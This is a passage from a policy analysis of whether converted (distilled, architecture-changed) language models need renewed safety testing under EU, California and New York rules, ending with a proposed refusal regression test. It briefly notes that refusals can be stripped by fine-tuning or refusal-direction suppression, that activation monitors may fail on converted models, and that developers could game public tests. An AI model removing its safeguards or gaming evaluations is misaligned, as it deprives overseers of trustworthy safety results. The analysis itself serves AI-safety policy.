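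The act also covers only very severe harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as one in which the model gives expert help with a biological weapon. A frontier model that stopped refusing such requests after conversion would clearly be relevant, but one that began to help with ordinary fraud or harassment probably would not.

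New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), in March 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and the same words about substantially modified models. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

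The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) came closer to covering conversion because it counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its training compute cost more than $5 million. The amendment removed this provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

Conversion would probably have escaped the original law as well. Its definition of distillation covered only using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one, and in most conversions the two models are about the same size. The cost threshold was also more than 2,500 times what Goldstein and colleagues estimated for converting a 72-billion-parameter model. However, the original law required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer tested whether someone could modify a frontier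 model, or use it to create another one, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That would have given the original developer a reason to consider conversion before releasing a model's weights. The amendment replaced the protocol with a framework like California's.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1/140 of the compute set by the 10^26 threshold, so neither state's law applies to the model or its converted versions. It is less clear whether the laws would cover an outsider who converted an open frontier model. Both define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train the model. On the most natural reading, someone who uses a tiny fraction of that amount for a conversion does not qualify. However, the definition of a frontier model counts the compute for later modifications as well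 as the original run, and Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them.

| Rule | What decides whether a change counts | Outsider converts an open 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | a significant change, usually shown by compute above a third of the original | no provider duties |
| California, SB 53 | the developer's own published criteria, for models above 10^26 operations | not covered |
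| New York, amended RAISE Act | the same | not covered |
| New York, original RAISE Act | distillation from a frontier model costing over $5 million | not covered |

### The developers' own triggers

Because the state laws let large developers set the criteria, the companies' own frameworks matter more than before. Older versions of these frameworks mostly tied new evaluations to rising capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) had risen fourfold, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

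OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered distilled models only if they showed an unexpectedly large increase in capability. It also covered significant changes in how the company deployed a model if earlier safety reports no longer applied, which is closer to what a conversion needs. The companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

Conversion would seldom trigger a new evaluation under a capability-based rule, since most students score somewhat below their teachers. A framework could cover conversions by also requiring the company to repeat its safeguard tests whenever it changes a model's architecture, even if capabilities have not increased.

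### Quantization and ordinary fine-tuning

Any argument for testing converted models also has implications for two much more common changes, quantization and ordinary fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, reduces the memory for an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to 4. Ordinary fine-tuning usually adapts a model to a particular subject or style.

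| | Quantization | Fine-tuning | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | same behavior, less memory | new behavior | same behavior, less memory |
| Attention mechanism | kept | kept | partly or wholly replaced |
| Further training | often none | yes | yes |
| Main risk to refusal | rounding errors | training data | new layers and training data |

Quantization is the clearest example of why compute is an incomplete measure. Simple methods don't train the model, so they use almost no compute even if rounding changes every weight. Quantization keeps the calculation the same apart from rounding errors, which a developer can reduce by using more bits. Conversion has no setting that gradually turns the recurrent layers back into the original attention layers, although a developer can keep more of the attention layers.

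Fine-tuning and conversion can both weaken refusal through their training data. But people who fine-tune a model generally expect it to behave differently, while a converted model often comes with the claim that it performs about as well as the original. A business might therefore swap it in without repeating its own tests.

The size of the risk alone would hardly justify requiring tests for conversion but not for fine-tuning, because refusal losses from ordinary fine-tuning are well documented, while losses from conversion are mainly inferred. A rule could still begin with conversions, which are far less common and so would require fewer tests in total. Basing the duty on what the developer claims would be more consistent. Anyone who offers a quantized, fine-tuned or converted model as a replacement for a safety-trained chat model would have to show that its refusals are intact.

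### The case for a full re-evaluation

No one seems to have argued in print that every converted chat model needs a full safety evaluation, so the case for requiring one has to rest on evidence about conversion and related changes. The closest published rule is the EU's requirement that providers keep assessing models with systemic risk throughout their lifecycle.

The best argument for a full new evaluation is that a short test can find only the failures its designers expected. A converted model may have weaknesses that the teacher lacks, such as losing earlier instructions when it reads certain text, and a test suite written for transformers might not cover them. A monitor that reads the teacher's internal activations could also fail on the converted model, even if the refusal rate stays the same.

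Requiring a new evaluation by default would also put the cost on developers, who are best placed to bear it. They know which layers and data changed and benefit from the cheaper model, while users usually see only a model card. The evaluations would also provide the missing comparisons between student models and their teachers.

But a full evaluation would repeat much work that probably still applies. Safety evaluations of advanced models test both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The capability results carry over fairly well, unlike the safeguard results. If the teacher could not help design a biological weapon, a student with slightly lower scores probably can't either.

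However, a student may gain abilities if it learns from a larger teacher or receives new training data. If generation takes less compute, the model could also reason for longer with the same amount of compute, which might improve its results on difficult tasks. A developer could run a few capability tests first, and run the rest of the evaluation only if the student does better than its teacher. For a model with systemic risk, where a missed failure could be very harmful, a full evaluation of the safeguards still seems reasonable.

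### The case against a special duty for small open models

Official sources support largely exempting small models from such duties, though not specifically for conversion. In AGORA's text of SB 53, California's legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepts that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation. The European Commission likewise says its high threshold is meant to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

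Cost is a strong argument for this position. If a student or small company can convert a large model for under $2,000, even a modest evaluation by outside experts could cost more than the conversion. Requiring one would probably lead to fewer public conversions, less research on them, and more models shared without documentation.

The safety benefit may also be small. Anyone with the weights of an open chat model can remove much of its refusal by fine-tuning it or by suppressing its refusal direction. Testing every conversion would therefore do little to stop someone who wants a model that answers harmful requests, because they could alter the unconverted model just as easily.

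The argument that people can alter the weights anyway is persuasive about those who set out to misuse a model. But refusals also matter when a teenager asks a homework assistant how to lose weight dangerously fast, or when an angry customer asks a company's chatbot for help threatening someone. The businesses behind these products did not choose to remove the model's safeguards and may not know that conversion could have weakened them.

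A small developer could deal with much of this problem by stating on the model card that nobody has compared the converted model's refusals with the teacher's. This would take almost no effort, and a business reading the card would know that it needs to run its own tests. Someone converting a model purely for research would have no further duty.

### The case for a short regression test

A middle position is to require a short regression test, which checks whether a change has damaged something that worked before. The developer would run a small version of the direct test described earlier, with only the teacher and the student, and would do a full evaluation only if the student did clearly worse. The code of practice already allows, in general, one model's results to be used for another when the two are similar enough, but none of these rules extends this to refusals after conversion.

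Such a test needs negligible compute. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter teacher and student each handle 500 requests, with each request and its answer totaling 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used for the conversion. If a judge model ten times larger then reads all the requests and answers, the total is still about 1/7,000. Most of the effort would be human work, choosing prompts and checking the judge, which many developers could share through a public test suite.

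A required test would need a carefully chosen pass mark. If a developer could pass by finding no statistically significant difference between the student and the teacher, the easiest way to pass would be to test very few prompts. Suppose that among 100 harmful prompts, the student answers 6 that the teacher refuses and refuses 2 that the teacher answers. The student's measured refusal rate is 4 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 9.5. The student would pass because the interval includes zero, even though it may well have lost a substantial part of its refusals.

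A better rule would set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. With a limit of 5 points, the student in this example would fail, and its developer could test more prompts or repair the model. A student that had lost nothing could pass without a very large test. If it disagreed with its teacher on 4% of prompts, equally often in each direction, about 125 prompts would give it an 80% chance of passing. If they disagreed on 10%, it would need about 310 for the same chance.

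Passing the evaluation would still leave some risks unexamined. Tang and Yen found, for example, that a model's harmful choices as an agent can change while its refusal scores stay the same. Developers might also train on the test prompts if they are public, which would improve the result without making the model much safer. A regulator could keep some prompts private, but small developers would then need someone to run the test for them.

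Comparing the student only with its teacher can also hide poor safety in both models. If the teacher refuses 60% of harmful requests and the student 59%, the conversion has preserved the teacher's behavior, but both models fail to refuse at least 40% of those requests. The developer should therefore publish both refusal rates as well as the difference.

For most converted chat models, the regression test seems the best of the three options. It targets the loss that conversion is most likely to cause, and a developer who can afford the conversion can also afford the test. It would be reasonable to require it of anyone who offers a student as a replacement for its teacher. Models with systemic risk should also undergo a full evaluation of their safeguards, regardless of who converts them.
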